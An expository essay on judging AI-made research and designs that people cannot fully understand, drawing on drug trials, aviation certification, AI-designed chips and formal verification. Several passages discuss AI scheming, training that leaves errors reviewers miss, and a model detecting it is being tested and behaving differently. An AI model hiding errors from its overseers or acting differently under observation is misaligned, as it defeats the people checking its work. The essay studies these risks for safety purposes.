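Researchers can't put an AI in a position to do serious harm and wait to see whether it does. They have to study substitutes, such as tests of honesty or weaker models that they have deliberately given a flaw, and then decide how far the results apply to the AI they care about. If a model tells the truth in 10,000 test conversations, somebody still has to judge whether it would do so when a lie would gain it something that no test can offer.

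The other task is combining evidence whose errors are correlated. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each give some reason to think a new AI isn't scheming, and that all rely on the same theory of how AI systems behave. As an invented example of how much this can matter, suppose a reader starts with a 50% probability that the AI is scheming, and each paper's result is twice as likely if it isn't. If the ten results are independent, they multiply the odds against scheming by 2¹⁰, or 1,024, and the probability of scheming falls to about 0.1%.

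Now suppose that there is still a 10% chance that the shared theory is wrong, and that all ten results are worthless if it is. In that case the probability of scheming remains 50%. The overall figure is

0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 50% ≈ 5%,

which is about fifty times as high, although none of the ten papers contains a mistake of its own. Another hundred papers that rely on the theory would not bring the figure below 5%. Only research that tests the theory could do that.

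In practice, researchers won't know all the assumptions that their papers share. Checking the papers two at a time is not enough, because three results can be linked even when no two of them are. (When two coins are tossed, the first result, the second result and whether they match are independent in pairs, but any two of them determine the third.) A commenter on Bowkis and colleagues' LessWrong summary compared the problem to the pricing of mortgage securities before 2008. Analysts had estimated how defaults were correlated from a period in which house prices had only risen. Each model looked right by the standards of the time, and they failed together when prices fell. The commenter doubted that cleverer ways of combining the evidence would have helped, since all of it came from the same period.

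### Why errors in AI work may be harder to find

Human research has these problems too. Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons to expect them to be worse when AI does the research.

**Optimisation pressure.** Training on human approval removes the errors that people notice and leaves the others. Suppose an AI's work contains ten obvious errors, which reviewers catch 90% of the time, and ten subtle ones, which they catch 10% of the time. They catch ten of the twenty. If training removes exactly those ten, one obvious error and nine subtle ones remain, and at the same rates reviewers will catch about two of them. They now miss about eight errors instead of ten, but the share they catch has fallen from 50% to 18%, and a review that finds only two errors makes the work look much better than it is. The paper adds that continued pressure could make the errors harder to spot.

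Reviewers learn from experience what mistakes people tend to make, but an AI may make different ones. Some are easy to fix. If a test file's name reveals the test, a reviewer who thinks of this can fix it in seconds. Others are harder to notice. Models can sometimes recognise who wrote a text from subtle clues, so a model might detect that another AI wrote the conversation it was given and infer that it was being tested. A human reviewer could read the same conversation and see nothing wrong.

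Copies of one AI would produce more correlated research than separate human teams. Ten human teams studying the same question share some biases, but they have different training and habits. Ten copies of one AI have the same weights (the numbers inside a neural network that are set during training) and learned from the same data. If one copy misreads a graph, the others will probably misread it too, and their agreement will look like confirmation.

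A reviewer comparing every pair of reports for shared assumptions has 45 pairs to check with ten reports and 499,500 with a thousand. People who face that much material are also likely to hurry. The paper considers letting an AI choose the few most important reports, but then the reviewers have to trust its choice.

**Arguments that people cannot evaluate.** The AI's argument may rely on concepts that people don't have, or on patterns it found in more data than anyone could read. Leike's example of an AI with an unexplained but reliable sense of which numbers are prime would fit here. Of the five reasons, this is the closest to Yudkowsky's air conditioner example.

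Only some of these problems get worse as AI becomes more capable. Arguments beyond human understanding clearly do. Optimisation pressure probably does too, since an AI that understands its reviewers better has more ways to satisfy them, but further training could have the same effect without making the AI more capable. Bowkis and colleagues also expect more capable systems to design more elaborate experiments and to be able to misbehave in more ways, which gives reviewers more to check.

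The volume of reports can grow without the AI becoming more capable. A developer who runs the same AI on a hundred times as many computers gets far more reports but no more reviewers. Correlated mistakes come from using copies of the same AI, so they can occur at any level of ability, but they do more damage as volume grows because people rely on more reports that could all be wrong together. Alien mistakes come from the difference between AI and people, and a more capable AI might make fewer of them. A developer can therefore reduce some of these problems by asking for less research or by using several unrelated AI systems, but neither would help with an argument that nobody can follow.

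### How far the argument reaches

In most fields, according to the paper, later experiments or failures in use expose the mistakes that reviewers miss. This has worked well in physics, but less well in psychology because its hypotheses are harder to test. A grid operator who starts with one small district would also discover mistakes through local power cuts. Bowkis and colleagues think that alignment lacks this safeguard, because a wrong assessment could put a dangerous AI into use before anyone found the error.

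Joe Carlsmith is somewhat more hopeful about the experimental part of alignment research. In *Can we safely automate alignment research* (2025), he argues that it looks like normal science, which people have a fairly good record of evaluating. That record supports his view, though people built it in fields where mistakes usually became apparent later.

Bowkis and colleagues discuss two remedies and find both incomplete. Developers could train an AI on a related task that people can judge, such as predicting the results of existing honesty tests, and hope that it also becomes good at designing new ones. But they could not measure whether it had, because that would require judging the new tests. Developers could also use scalable oversight, which refers to methods that help a weaker judge evaluate a stronger AI, often by splitting a hard question into easier parts. But some of the parts would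 still need difficult judgements, and existing methods have no good way to combine correlated answers.

One commenter on LessWrong doubted that people would be fooled in the way Bowkis and colleagues describe. The commenter argued that people who know AI research contains hidden errors will give it less weight, so a million AI papers might change their minds only as much as a few thousand human ones. The main harm would then be wasted effort. This is plausible for careful readers, but they would have to guess how much to discount the research, and they would have little evidence to go on if nobody finds the errors. A developer in a hurry to release a product also has a reason to discount it only slightly.

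Another commenter, who tests robots and other physical systems, thought the paper made one part of the problem look harder than it is. Engineers in that field list the kinds of situation that matter and measure how many their tests have covered. For the grid controller, these might be combinations of load, temperature and failed lines. The engineers also search for kinds of situation missing from the list, and turn each failure they find into a routine check. The commenter did not claim that such a list could ever be complete, or that the list would help with combining correlated evidence. On this view, the hardest remaining problem would be a system that behaves differently because someone is measuring it.

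## The view that trials and regulation can approve what nobody understands

Doctors have used some drugs with good evidence of what they did to patients but without knowing how they did it. They have used general anaesthetics since the 1840s, and researchers still disagree about how these drugs switch off consciousness. Aspirin went on sale in 1899, but the pharmacologist John Vane did not work out how it relieves pain until 1971. Psychiatrists still lack a full explanation of why lithium helps people with bipolar disorder.

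Some people think an AI's designs can be approved the way new medicines and engineering designs are. Yudkowsky argues that nobody can tell by inspecting a superior plan whether its consequences will be good. But a trial doesn't require anyone to foresee the consequences, because researchers produce them on a small scale and count them.

Suppose researchers give each of 2,000 patients either a new drug or a placebo, and toss a coin to decide which. The two groups will be similar in age, diet and genes, and in any factors affecting the disease that nobody has thought of. In a double-blind trial, neither the patients nor their doctors know who is taking the drug, so their expectations can't bias the result. If one group does better by more than chance would explain, the drug is very probably the cause. Researchers can draw this conclusion without knowing how the drug works.

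The comparison also provides a test oracle where there seemed to be none. Nobody can say how a particular patient would have fared without the drug, but the placebo group shows how similar patients fared. The engineers with the grid controller could do the same by tossing a coin each week to choose whether the old or new controller runs the grid. After two years they would have about fifty weeks of each to compare, though probably few with severe storms.

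### The stages of a drug trial

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides which drugs companies may sell. Before a company gives a new drug to people, it must submit its animal results and its plan for the trial. The agency then has 30 days to review them, and can stop the trial if the risk to volunteers is unreasonable. The FDA's *Step 3*, a guide for the public, describes four phases of testing in people:

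| Phase | Participants | Length | What researchers can detect | Drugs that move on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 to 100 healthy volunteers or patients | Several months | Quick and common side effects, and the dose people can tolerate | About 70% |
| 2 | Up to several hundred patients | Several months to 2 years | More side effects and early signs of benefit | About 33% |
| 3 | 300 to 3,000 patients | 1 to 4 years | Whether patients benefit, and less common or slower side effects | 25–30% |
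| 4 (after approval) | Several thousand patients | Varies | Rare or late harm in ordinary use | – |

A drug's first human trials are small partly to limit the harm if it proves dangerous. In 2006, six healthy men in London received an antibody called TGN1412, which monkeys had tolerated at far higher doses. Within hours all six were critically ill, and their organs began to fail. They survived, and the drug never reached the thousands of patients who might have taken it later. The doctors could have exposed fewer people by waiting more than a few minutes between volunteers, and European regulators later recommended longer gaps.

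Phase 2 trials are usually too small to show whether a drug is beneficial. Researchers use them to learn more about side effects and to plan the phase 3 trials, which provide most of the evidence for approval. A company normally needs good results from two large controlled trials. At the usual statistical threshold, an ineffective drug has about a 1 in 40 chance of looking better than a placebo in one trial, and about a 1 in 1,600 chance of doing so in both.

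Multiplying the FDA's three percentages suggests that about 6% of the drugs that enter phase 1 get through phase 3. *Diffusion Models at the Drug Discovery Frontier*, a review of AI methods for designing drugs, puts the approval rate at a similar 7.9% and the median length of clinical development at 8.3 years. Companies drop some drugs for commercial reasons rather than for lack of safety or benefit. Still, all the drugs that entered trials had looked promising in the laboratory. Trials often show that the people who know a drug best were wrong about it, which is what one would want from a check on designs that nobody understands.

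Approval is also provisional. Doctors and manufacturers report suspected side effects to the regulator, which can require new warnings, ask for further trials or take the drug off the market.

### Rentosertib

Idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis is a disease that scars the lungs and typically kills people within three or four years of diagnosis. The drug developer Insilico Medicine used one AI system to choose a protein called TNIK as a target and another to design a molecule that blocks it. The company reported in *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* that this took about 18 months. It then tested the molecule, now called rentosertib, in a phase 1 trial with 78 healthy people.

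The phase 2a results appeared in *Nature Medicine* in June 2025. According to Springer Nature Communities' *AI Meets IPF*, the company's own account of the trial, researchers at 22 sites in China enrolled 71 patients. They randomly assigned 17 to a placebo and 18 to each of three doses: 30 mg once a day, 30 mg twice a day and 60 mg once a day. The trial was double-blind and treatment lasted 12 weeks.

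The main measure of benefit was forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can breathe out after a deep breath. AJMC's *AI-Derived Therapy for IPF Shows Potential in Phase 2a Trial* reports that it rose by an average of 98.4 ml in the 60 mg group (95% confidence interval 10.9 to 185.9) and fell by 20.3 ml in the placebo group (−116.1 to 75.6). The difference of 119 ml is promising in a disease where lung capacity normally declines. But the groups were small, and a rough calculation from the two intervals gives a range of about −10 ml to 250 ml for the drug's true advantage, so the trial doesn't establish whether the drug helps.

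The side effects are just as hard to interpret. Serious adverse events occurred in three of the 17 patients on placebo. In the drug groups, which had 18 patients each, they occurred in two patients on 30 mg once a day, four on 30 mg twice a day and seven on 60 mg once a day. The company describes the rate as low in every group, although seven in 18 is about 39%. If 60 mg once a day were no more dangerous than placebo, chance would still produce a result at least this unfavourable to the drug about 15% of the time. The dose with the best lung results may also be the most harmful, but the 35 patients in these two groups are too few to tell.

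The next trials should settle more of this. *A Scoping Review of Emerging Treatments in the Pipeline* describes a similar phase 2a trial planned for 60 patients in the United States. Insilico Medicine (2026) announced on 9 September that the first patient had received the drug in a phase 3 trial. This trial will compare the drug with a placebo in 320 patients at 47 Chinese centres, and treatment will last 52 weeks instead of 12. Researchers will measure how fast lung capacity declines and how long patients go before their disease gets worse.

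Rentosertib's developers know that it blocks the protein TNIK and which chemical bonds hold it in place, so it is not a drug that nobody understands. They could not work out in advance whether blocking TNIK would help a person with scarred lungs, but the benefit to patients is equally uncertain for most drugs that chemists design. The trial would have run the same way, and its results would mean the same, even if the target had been unknown.

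### How often AI-discovered drugs succeed

AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* (2026) reports that no drug discovered or designed by AI had full FDA approval as of October 2026. The closest was zasocitinib, a psoriasis treatment for which the tracker projects an FDA decision in early 2027. Gardner (2026) reported in *Takeda's $4B TYK2 drug tops Bristol Myers' Sotyktu in head-to-head test* that it had beaten a rival drug in a direct comparison. Whether zasocitinib counts as AI-discovered is disputed, because the company that found it combined machine learning with physics-based simulation, but the dispute doesn't affect the trial result. In City News Service's *AI Drug Discovery Has Found Buyers. Now Comes the Hard Part* (2026), Ren Feng, Insilico's co-chief executive, makes a similar point about drug companies that buy a finished candidate: "They don't care whether it was made using AI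 or by people."

The published success rates are as follows:

| Phase | AI-discovered drugs | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (analysis of trials to the end of 2023) | 80–90% | 40–65% historically |
| 2 (same analysis) | About 40% | About 40% historically |
| 2 (figures reported in 2026) | 45% | 29% across the industry |
| 3 | No track record yet | – |

*Redefining drug discovery* explains that the phase 1 figure comes from 24 molecules, of which 21 succeeded. If their true success rate were 70%, the FDA's general figure, 24 molecules would produce at least 21 successes only about 4% of the time. So the advantage is probably real, but AI's skill may not be the reason. *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* reports an objection by Bender and colleagues that most of these programmes worked with well-studied biology and chemistry, where safety problems are less likely.

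*Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* gives a plausible explanation for the weaker results in phase 2. Phase 1 mostly tests whether a molecule is safe and how the body absorbs and clears it, and AI systems seem good at designing molecules that do well on these measures. Phase 2 tests whether acting on the chosen target helps patients, which depends on biology that the AI may have wrong. The chemist Michael Levitt made the related point at a conference in Shanghai that researchers have good computer models of atoms and proteins but not of patients.

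The newer phase 2 figures come from PYMNTS's *AI Drug Developers Post Higher Trial Success as Deals Hit $46 Billion*, which notes that the data are limited. They apply to biotech companies built around AI, and part of the gap comes from comparing them with an industry average of 29% instead of 40%. Ren himself told City News Service that AI-developed drugs had not yet shown a higher clinical success rate, mainly because too few had completed late-stage trials.

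Failed drugs are more informative than successful ones about whether trials can judge AI's designs. *AI in Drug Discovery* lists several failures, including REC-994, a drug from Recursion that showed limited efficacy. These candidates had passed screening by both the software and its users, so trials in patients caught bad AI designs that earlier checks had missed, though nobody can count the ones that the trials missed too.

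### Wireless chips

Chip designers have gone further than drug developers in using designs they cannot interpret. A wireless chip contains metal structures that split, filter and combine high-frequency signals. Engineers normally design these structures by adjusting the dimensions of a familiar shape until it performs well enough. Kaushik Sengupta's group at Princeton instead specified the performance they wanted and had a deep-learning system search for a layout that achieved it. Live Science's *AI-designed chips are so weird that 'humans cannot really understand them'* reports that the system produced designs in hours that would have taken people weeks.

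The chip layouts look random. "Humans cannot really understand them, but they can work better," Sengupta says in The Engineer's *AI confounds humans with improved chip designs*. He adds that circuits built around them achieved previously unattainable performance. Princeton University (2025) reports that the designs often outperform traditional chips. These are the designers' own comparisons, but another laboratory could measure the same quantities without understanding the layout.

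A group at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden used a similar method and made this kind of measurement. *AI-Assisted Deep-Learning-Based Design of High-Efficiency Class F Power Amplifiers*, by Zhou, Chang and colleagues, describes a neural network that predicts how a layout of tiny metal squares will behave, and a search program that uses the predictions to improve the layout. The group built an amplifier with one of the resulting layouts and measured an output of 41.6 dBm, or about 14 watts.

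Building the circuit matters because the search program chooses layouts using a neural network's predictions of how they will perform. If those predictions are too favourable for some layouts, the program will tend to choose them. Dreossi, Bryant and colleagues (2026) report in *Inverse Design of Multi-Layer Sub-Pixel-Resolution RF Passives Through Grayscale Diffusion* that their AI-designed circuit boards match the requested behaviour to within 0.77 decibels on average. That figure is also based on a neural network's predictions of what an instrument would measure.

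These circuits are also unusually easy to test. The specification gives, for each frequency, how much of a signal entering at one connection should come out at each of the others. A passive metal structure is linear, so its response to two signals together is the sum of its responses to each alone. Any signal in the intended range is a mixture of pure frequencies, so an engineer who tests the range in fine steps has in effect tested the structure on every signal it will carry, including ones nobody has thought of. Heat and ageing need separate tests, and this reasoning does not apply to an amplifier driven hard, because it stops being linear.

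The grid controller lacks this property. Its response to a storm and a failed line together is not the sum of its responses to each alone, so engineers can't deduce it from separate tests. The chips show that people can approve a design they don't understand if they understand how its responses to different inputs are related. That is a much weaker requirement than understanding the design, but approval still depends on someone meeting it.

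### What trials assume about harm

Trials protect the public best when the harm from a bad design is confined to the people in the trial, researchers can detect it, it appears before the trial ends, and it clears up when the treatment stops. The liver problems among patients taking rentosertib largely fitted this description. Blood tests could detect them within weeks, and the company reports that adverse events cleared up when patients stopped taking the drug.

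The painkiller rofecoxib caused a different kind of harm. Merck began selling it as Vioxx in 1999 for arthritis and other pain, because it was easier on the stomach than older painkillers. In a trial of about 8,000 patients, published in 2000, patients taking it had about half as many serious stomach problems as those taking naproxen, an older drug, but four or five times as many heart attacks. Merck suggested that naproxen protected the heart. The trial had no placebo group, so it could not show which drug was responsible for the difference.

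The answer came from a later trial that Merck ran to see whether rofecoxib could prevent growths in the bowel. It compared the drug with a placebo in about 2,600 people and was to last three years. In the trial, 46 people on the drug and 26 on the placebo had heart attacks, strokes or similar events, and Merck withdrew the drug in September 2004. By then about 20 million Americans had taken it. David Graham of the FDA and his colleagues later estimated that it had caused 88,000 to 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States.

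That last trial found about 1.5 events a year for every 100 people on the drug and 0.8 for every 100 on the placebo. At those rates, a six-month trial with 500 people in each group would produce about four events against two, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. Doctors were also unlikely to notice the problem in their own patients, because heart attacks are common among older people with arthritis. An unusual side effect, such as blue skin, would have raised the alarm after far fewer cases.

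A randomised trial did detect the harm, and nobody had to settle how the drug caused it, but the first warning came from research on the mechanism. In 1999, Garret FitzGerald's group at the University of Pennsylvania reported that drugs of this type reduced the body's production of prostacyclin, a substance that helps to prevent blood clots. This gave researchers a reason to look for heart attacks in particular. If nobody understood a drug at all, researchers would not know which of many possible harms to look for, and might run a long, expensive trial that measured the wrong things.

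Trials cannot protect against some other harms. A trial of refrigerators would not have detected the damage that chlorofluorocarbons did to the ozone layer, because the harm was spread across the whole planet and depended on how many refrigerators people used. If a design could do irreversible damage the first time anyone used it, a small trial would be no safer than full use.

### A regulator that relied on the maker

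Trials also depend on who chooses the conditions and who checks the results. The Boeing 737 MAX, an airliner that entered service in 2017, had software called MCAS that pushed the nose down when a single sensor indicated that the aircraft was pitched up too steeply. False readings triggered it repeatedly on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. The crews lost control of both aircraft, and 346 people died.

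The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies airliners in the United States, had delegated much of the work to Boeing employees acting on its behalf. Boeing originally designed the software to move the horizontal part of the tail by up to 0.6 degrees at a time. After test flights, Boeing raised this limit to 2.5 degrees, but key FAA staff either did not learn of the change or did not grasp its importance. An international panel of aviation authorities concluded in 2019 that the FAA had known too little about the software to judge independently whether Boeing's analysis was adequate.

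Boeing had tested what would happen if the software acted when it shouldn't. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board, Boeing's pilots practised responding to the resulting tail movement in a simulator, and the company assumed that airline crews would respond as quickly. The simulation was accurate for the conditions Boeing chose, but it left out the sensor failure that might cause such a movement. On the real flights, that failure also set off several alarms, so the crews had to work out what was happening amid conflicting warnings.

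Monitoring after approval did not prevent the second crash either. In December 2018, three months before that crash in Ethiopia, an FAA analysis estimated that without a fix, the fault could cause about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. The agency had warned pilots, and it let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing rewrote the software.

The software was fairly simple and the engineers who wrote it knew what it did, so none of this happened because people couldn't understand it. A regulator with enough time and access could have asked why it relied on one sensor. With the grid controller, the regulator might have nobody at the company to ask, because the company's engineers could be relying on the AI's safety analysis much as the FAA relied on Boeing's. An independent regulator would then have to choose its own test conditions and run the tests itself, which takes staff and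 money but not an understanding of the design.

### Whether trials can keep up

Trials also have to keep up with the number of candidates. Insilico Medicine reports that it takes an average of 13 months to go from starting a project to choosing a candidate drug, compared with an industry average of two and a half to four years. By late August 2026, it had chosen nine candidates that year. But the phase 3 trial of rentosertib will run until the end of 2029, because researchers have to follow patients for 52 weeks, however quickly a computer designed the drug.

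The FDA's figures allow a rough estimate of how many volunteers this takes. Suppose the three phases involve 60, 300 and 1,650 people, and drugs move on at the usual rates. On average, each drug that enters phase 1 will then need

60 + 0.7 × 300 + 0.7 × 0.33 × 1,650 ≈ 650 volunteers.

Since about 6% of drugs get through all three phases, each success takes about 10,000 volunteers. Testing ten times as many candidates of the same quality would take ten times as many volunteers, and ten times as many worthless drugs would pass by luck.

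Better candidates would reduce the number of volunteers needed for each success, but by less than one might expect. If the share of drugs that pass phase 2 rose from 33% to 45% and nothing else changed, each success would still take about 9,100 volunteers, because more drugs would go on to the largest trials, where most would fail. AI would reduce the number far more by identifying the drugs that would fail there before anyone tested them on people, but this is difficult without the models of patients that Levitt says are missing.

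Engineers have more room to speed up their tests. Brian Neff, an engineer at the instrument maker Liquid Instruments, told EEWorld that if AI produces designs ten times faster and checking stays the same, companies have only moved the bottleneck or made it worse. He suggests spending the time saved on more thorough checking, and using AI to propose failure conditions that people have overlooked. Neff also compares AI with a newly hired engineer, whose work is checked closely until good results justify checking it less. That seems sensible for work of the same kind, but a good record on earlier designs would be weak evidence about a much more ambitious one.

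### What regulators ask of AI-assisted designs

Drug regulators have so far paid more attention to AI that produces evidence than to AI that invents drugs. In January 2025, the FDA published draft guidance titled *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025). It covers AI that companies use to produce information about a drug's safety, efficacy or quality, but not AI that they use for drug discovery, according to Big Molecule Watch's *FDA publishes its first draft guidance on use of artificial intelligence* (2025). Its recommendations are not binding, and an official listing still described it as a draft in late July 2026.

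Suppose a company uses an AI model to predict which patients in a trial are at low risk of a dangerous reaction and can go home early. The draft recommends a seven-step assessment, which Faegre Drinker's *FDA issues detailed guidance for biopharma industry* describes as based on risk. The company would:

1. state the question that the model helps to answer;
2. define the model's context of use, meaning its exact role in answering it;
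3. assess the risk, which depends on how much the decision relies on the model and how serious a wrong decision would be;
4. plan how to show that the model is credible enough for that role;
5. carry out the plan;
6. record the results and any departures from the plan;
7. decide whether the model is adequate.

In this example, the risk is high if doctors send patients home based only on the model's output, and lower if they also rely on a blood test.

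The division makes sense if trials measure what they should. A molecule designed by AI has to pass the same trials as any other, so the FDA has little need to know where it came from. But if AI also selects the patients, reads the scans or fills in missing data, an error in the AI can make a bad drug look good, and the trial is no longer an independent check. This concern is already practical, since in December 2025 the FDA qualified its first AI tool for use in drug trials, a program that helps pathologists score liver biopsies (Singh, 2026, *AI in drug discovery*). The draft drew on more than 500 submissions with AI components since 2016. The FDA later counted more than 1,500, according to PYMNTS, which also reports that the FDA and the European Medicines Agency have introduced ten guiding principles for AI in drug development.

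Aviation regulators are much less willing to approve software that nobody can explain. Under DO-178C, the main standard for airborne software, developers must trace each requirement for the aircraft to the code that implements it and the tests that check it. They must also be able to trace the code back to a requirement, so that they can find any code that serves no stated purpose and either justify it or remove it. The standard is strictest for software whose failure could cause a crash.

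Tracing each part of a system to a requirement works badly for a neural network, because its behaviour comes from perhaps millions of weights and nobody can say which requirement any one of them serves. In a 2024 concept paper, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency proposed "learning assurance", in which developers also set requirements for the training data and the learning process and show that they have met them. This keeps some of the discipline of tracing, but it gives more assurance about how developers built the network than about why it behaves as it does.

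Current regulation therefore only partly supports the view. Drug regulators will approve a product whose mechanism is unknown if it passes its trials, whereas aviation regulators want an explanation as well as test results. This is possibly because medicine has no real alternative, since nobody has a specification of the human body. Aviation engineers write their own software and can choose designs they can explain. The grid engineers can do the same, but they lose some performance.

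### The Collingridge dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, argued in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) that people could easily change a technology when it is new, but they don't yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, so many people and businesses depend on it that changing it has become slow and expensive. Oil companies, for example, began selling leaded petrol in 1923 and could have dropped it then at little cost. By the time the evidence of harm was overwhelming, engines and refineries all over the world relied on it, and the last country to sell it for cars did not stop until 2021.

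Staged trials partly resolve this dilemma, because people can learn about a drug while few patients use it and the regulator can still refuse approval. They work less well when the harm appears only in wide use. Merck sold rofecoxib for five years before withdrawing it, though the withdrawal was quick because patients could switch to other painkillers. A controller that ran every grid in a country would be much harder to withdraw, especially if the operators had forgotten how to run the grids without it.

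One response comes from advocates of "anticipatory governance" and "responsible innovation", who want researchers, regulators and the public to consider a technology's possible effects while it is still easy to change. This can draw attention to harms that the developers had no reason to look for. But people can only discuss harms they can imagine, so the approach is weakest for the designs that worry Yudkowsky.

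Advocates of "permissionless innovation" would let people try new technologies by default and deal with problems as they arise. They argue that delay also does harm, since patients die while waiting for good drugs. This is reasonable for products whose harms are small or quickly corrected. But the argument depends on people being able to correct a mistake after they discover it, which Collingridge doubted.

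Collingridge's own answer was to favour choices that are easy to correct instead of relying on forecasts. A decision-maker who can't know whether a technology is harmful can still ask how long it would take to discover a mistake and how much it would cost to reverse it. The grid operator might install the new controller in one district at a time, keep the old one in working order, and have staff run the grid without the new one for a few days each month. These precautions all cost money and will look wasteful if the controller performs well for years. They also guard only against failures that leave the operator enough time to switch back.

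## The view that proof should replace testing

Even a very large trial covers only the cases it includes, but for some designs a mathematical proof can cover every case. Formal verification means proving that a design meets its specification, with a computer checking every step of the proof. The strongest advocates of this approach want AI to supply such a proof with everything it designs, so that people could use the design without testing it, understanding it or trusting the AI.

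### A proof for every input

Programs that search a sorted list often need the midpoint between two positions in it. The obvious method is to add the positions and halve the total. Many programs store whole numbers only up to 2,147,483,647. In these programs, the method works for any list with fewer than about a billion entries. In a longer list, the total can exceed the limit and wrap round to a negative number, which sends the search to a position that doesn't exist. The Java programming language's standard library contained this bug for about nine years before Joshua Bloch, who had written the code, publicised it in 2006.

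The old code could pass tests on millions of lists of ordinary length. To verify a corrected version, an engineer starts with a specification. Let M be 2,147,483,647, and let lo and hi be any two whole numbers with 0 ≤ lo ≤ hi ≤ M. The program must return a whole number from lo to hi, and no number in its calculation may exceed M.

The code subtracts lo from hi to get d, halves d and rounds down to get h, and returns lo + h. The proof has four steps:

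1. Since lo ≤ hi, d is at least 0. Since lo is at least 0, d is at most hi, and so at most M.
2. Halving d and rounding down gives a number between 0 and d, so 0 ≤ h ≤ d.
3. Adding lo throughout gives lo ≤ lo + h ≤ lo + d.
4. Since lo + d = hi, the result lies between lo and hi, and it can't exceed M.

These steps cover about 2.3 × 10¹⁸ pairs of numbers. A computer testing a billion pairs a second would need 73 years to try them all. The same proof fails at the start for the old code, because lo + hi can exceed M, so anyone who attempted it would find the bug.

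For a computer to check the proof, each step has to be written in a formal language, together with the rule that justifies it, such as "if a ≤ b, then a + c ≤ b + c". The checker compares each step with its list of permitted rules and rejects the proof if any step doesn't fit. It can be a short program because it doesn't have to find the steps itself. The physicist Max Tegmark (2025), in *Provably Safe AI*, puts the length at 300 lines of Python. The checker works the same way whether the proof came from a careful mathematician or a deceptive AI.

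A checker can have bugs, and Lean, the proof-checking language most mathematicians now use, has had some. But programmers have written versions of its central checking code in several languages, and Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* points out that a bug in one version is unlikely to appear in another. Cook adds in *Automation and Validation* that a wrong proof would pass only if its error happened to exploit an unknown bug, and he thinks people are far more likely to prove the wrong thing.

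### The case for provably safe AI

Tegmark and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in *Provably Safe Systems* (2023) that proof is the only reliable way to control an AI much more capable than people. Such an AI might find a way round any barrier people devise, but however capable it is, it can't prove a false statement or do something mathematically impossible. They also proposed chips that run a program only if it comes with a proof that it obeys certain rules.

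This directly answers Yudkowsky's argument about superior plans. People don't need to foresee how the AI's design works, because they only have to state which results they will accept. The AI then has to find a design that comes with a proof, which rules out many designs that would work but nobody can prove anything about.

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues developed a more general proposal in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). It has three parts, which for the grid controller might look like this:

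- A world model is a mathematical description of how the design's actions affect its surroundings. It would include the equations for how current divides among the lines, the range of possible loads, and which equipment may fail.
- A safety specification describes which effects are acceptable. It might require that no line stays above its thermal limit for more than ten minutes.
- A verifier produces a proof, which others can check, that the controller meets the specification in the world model.

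The proposal also allows weaker guarantees, such as a proof that the chance of an overload is below one in a million per year. This makes it more practical, since few real systems are safe in every possible case.

Proving anything about a large neural network is very hard, so Tegmark would not install one as the controller. He would use it to discover a good method, then have AI rewrite that method as ordinary code with a proof. He conjectures that AI will get better at this rewriting as it becomes more intelligent. The decision tree that outperformed Dmitruka and Freivalds' neural network slightly supports the conjecture. But it could fail for exactly the designs that nobody understands, because an AI that judges a situation from millions of weak patterns may have no short method to rewrite as code.

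### How well AI writes verified code

Tegmark calls the software part of this plan "vericoding". A person writes a formal specification, and AI writes both the program and a proof that the program meets it. Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025) tried this with nine language models in *A benchmark for vericoding*. In one task, the program has to add two binary numbers stored as lists of digits. The specification requires that the answer contain only 0s and 1s and that its value equal the sum of the two inputs.

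The models worked in Dafny, Verus (which verifies programs written in Rust) and Lean. Dafny and Verus fill in much of a proof automatically, while Lean leaves more of it to the writer. Each model had five attempts at most tasks and saw the checker's error messages after each failure.

| Language | Best single model | Solved by at least one of the nine |
|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 67.5% | 82% |
| Verus/Rust | 30.9% | 44% |
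| Lean | 17.9% | 27% |

Tegmark quotes the right-hand column, which pools the results of nine models. Pooling makes sense here because a user can run all nine and keep any program that passes the checker.

He also reports that AI's success rate at an easier task, filling in the missing parts of a proof for an existing program, rose from 68% to 96% in a year. But the 68% was for one model and the 96% is for several models pooled. The best single model in Bursuc and colleagues' study reached 89%, which is a fairer comparison with the 68% and still a large improvement. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) notes that this benchmark doesn't fully test whether AI can repair a bad specification or build proofs within a large existing codebase.

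Most of the tasks need fewer than 100 lines of code, and the models failed more often on longer solutions. The models date from 2025, so these rates probably understate what AI can do now, but more recent results depend heavily on the setting. *Happiness U-Curve* (Kim, 2026) describes an AI agent that tried to prove 72 properties of data-processing software, all of which people could prove. It proved 10 by itself and 26 when Kim's group gave it templates for common kinds of proof.

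### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

AI-written proofs have gone furthest in mathematics. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, in 372 groups of related results. According to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, the company had given the model roughly 4,000 problems and published what it judged significant. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results come with a Lean proof. OpenAI warned that some of the rest could be wrong.

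OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day. A sign error had invalidated the central argument of one, and the other two relied on its construction, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). OpenAI also revised 14 others, in some cases correcting the proof or the statement. The company says its own audit found the problems, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, while Scientific American credited outside experts with finding the error. People can easily miss a sign error in a long calculation, but Lean would reject the step that contained it.

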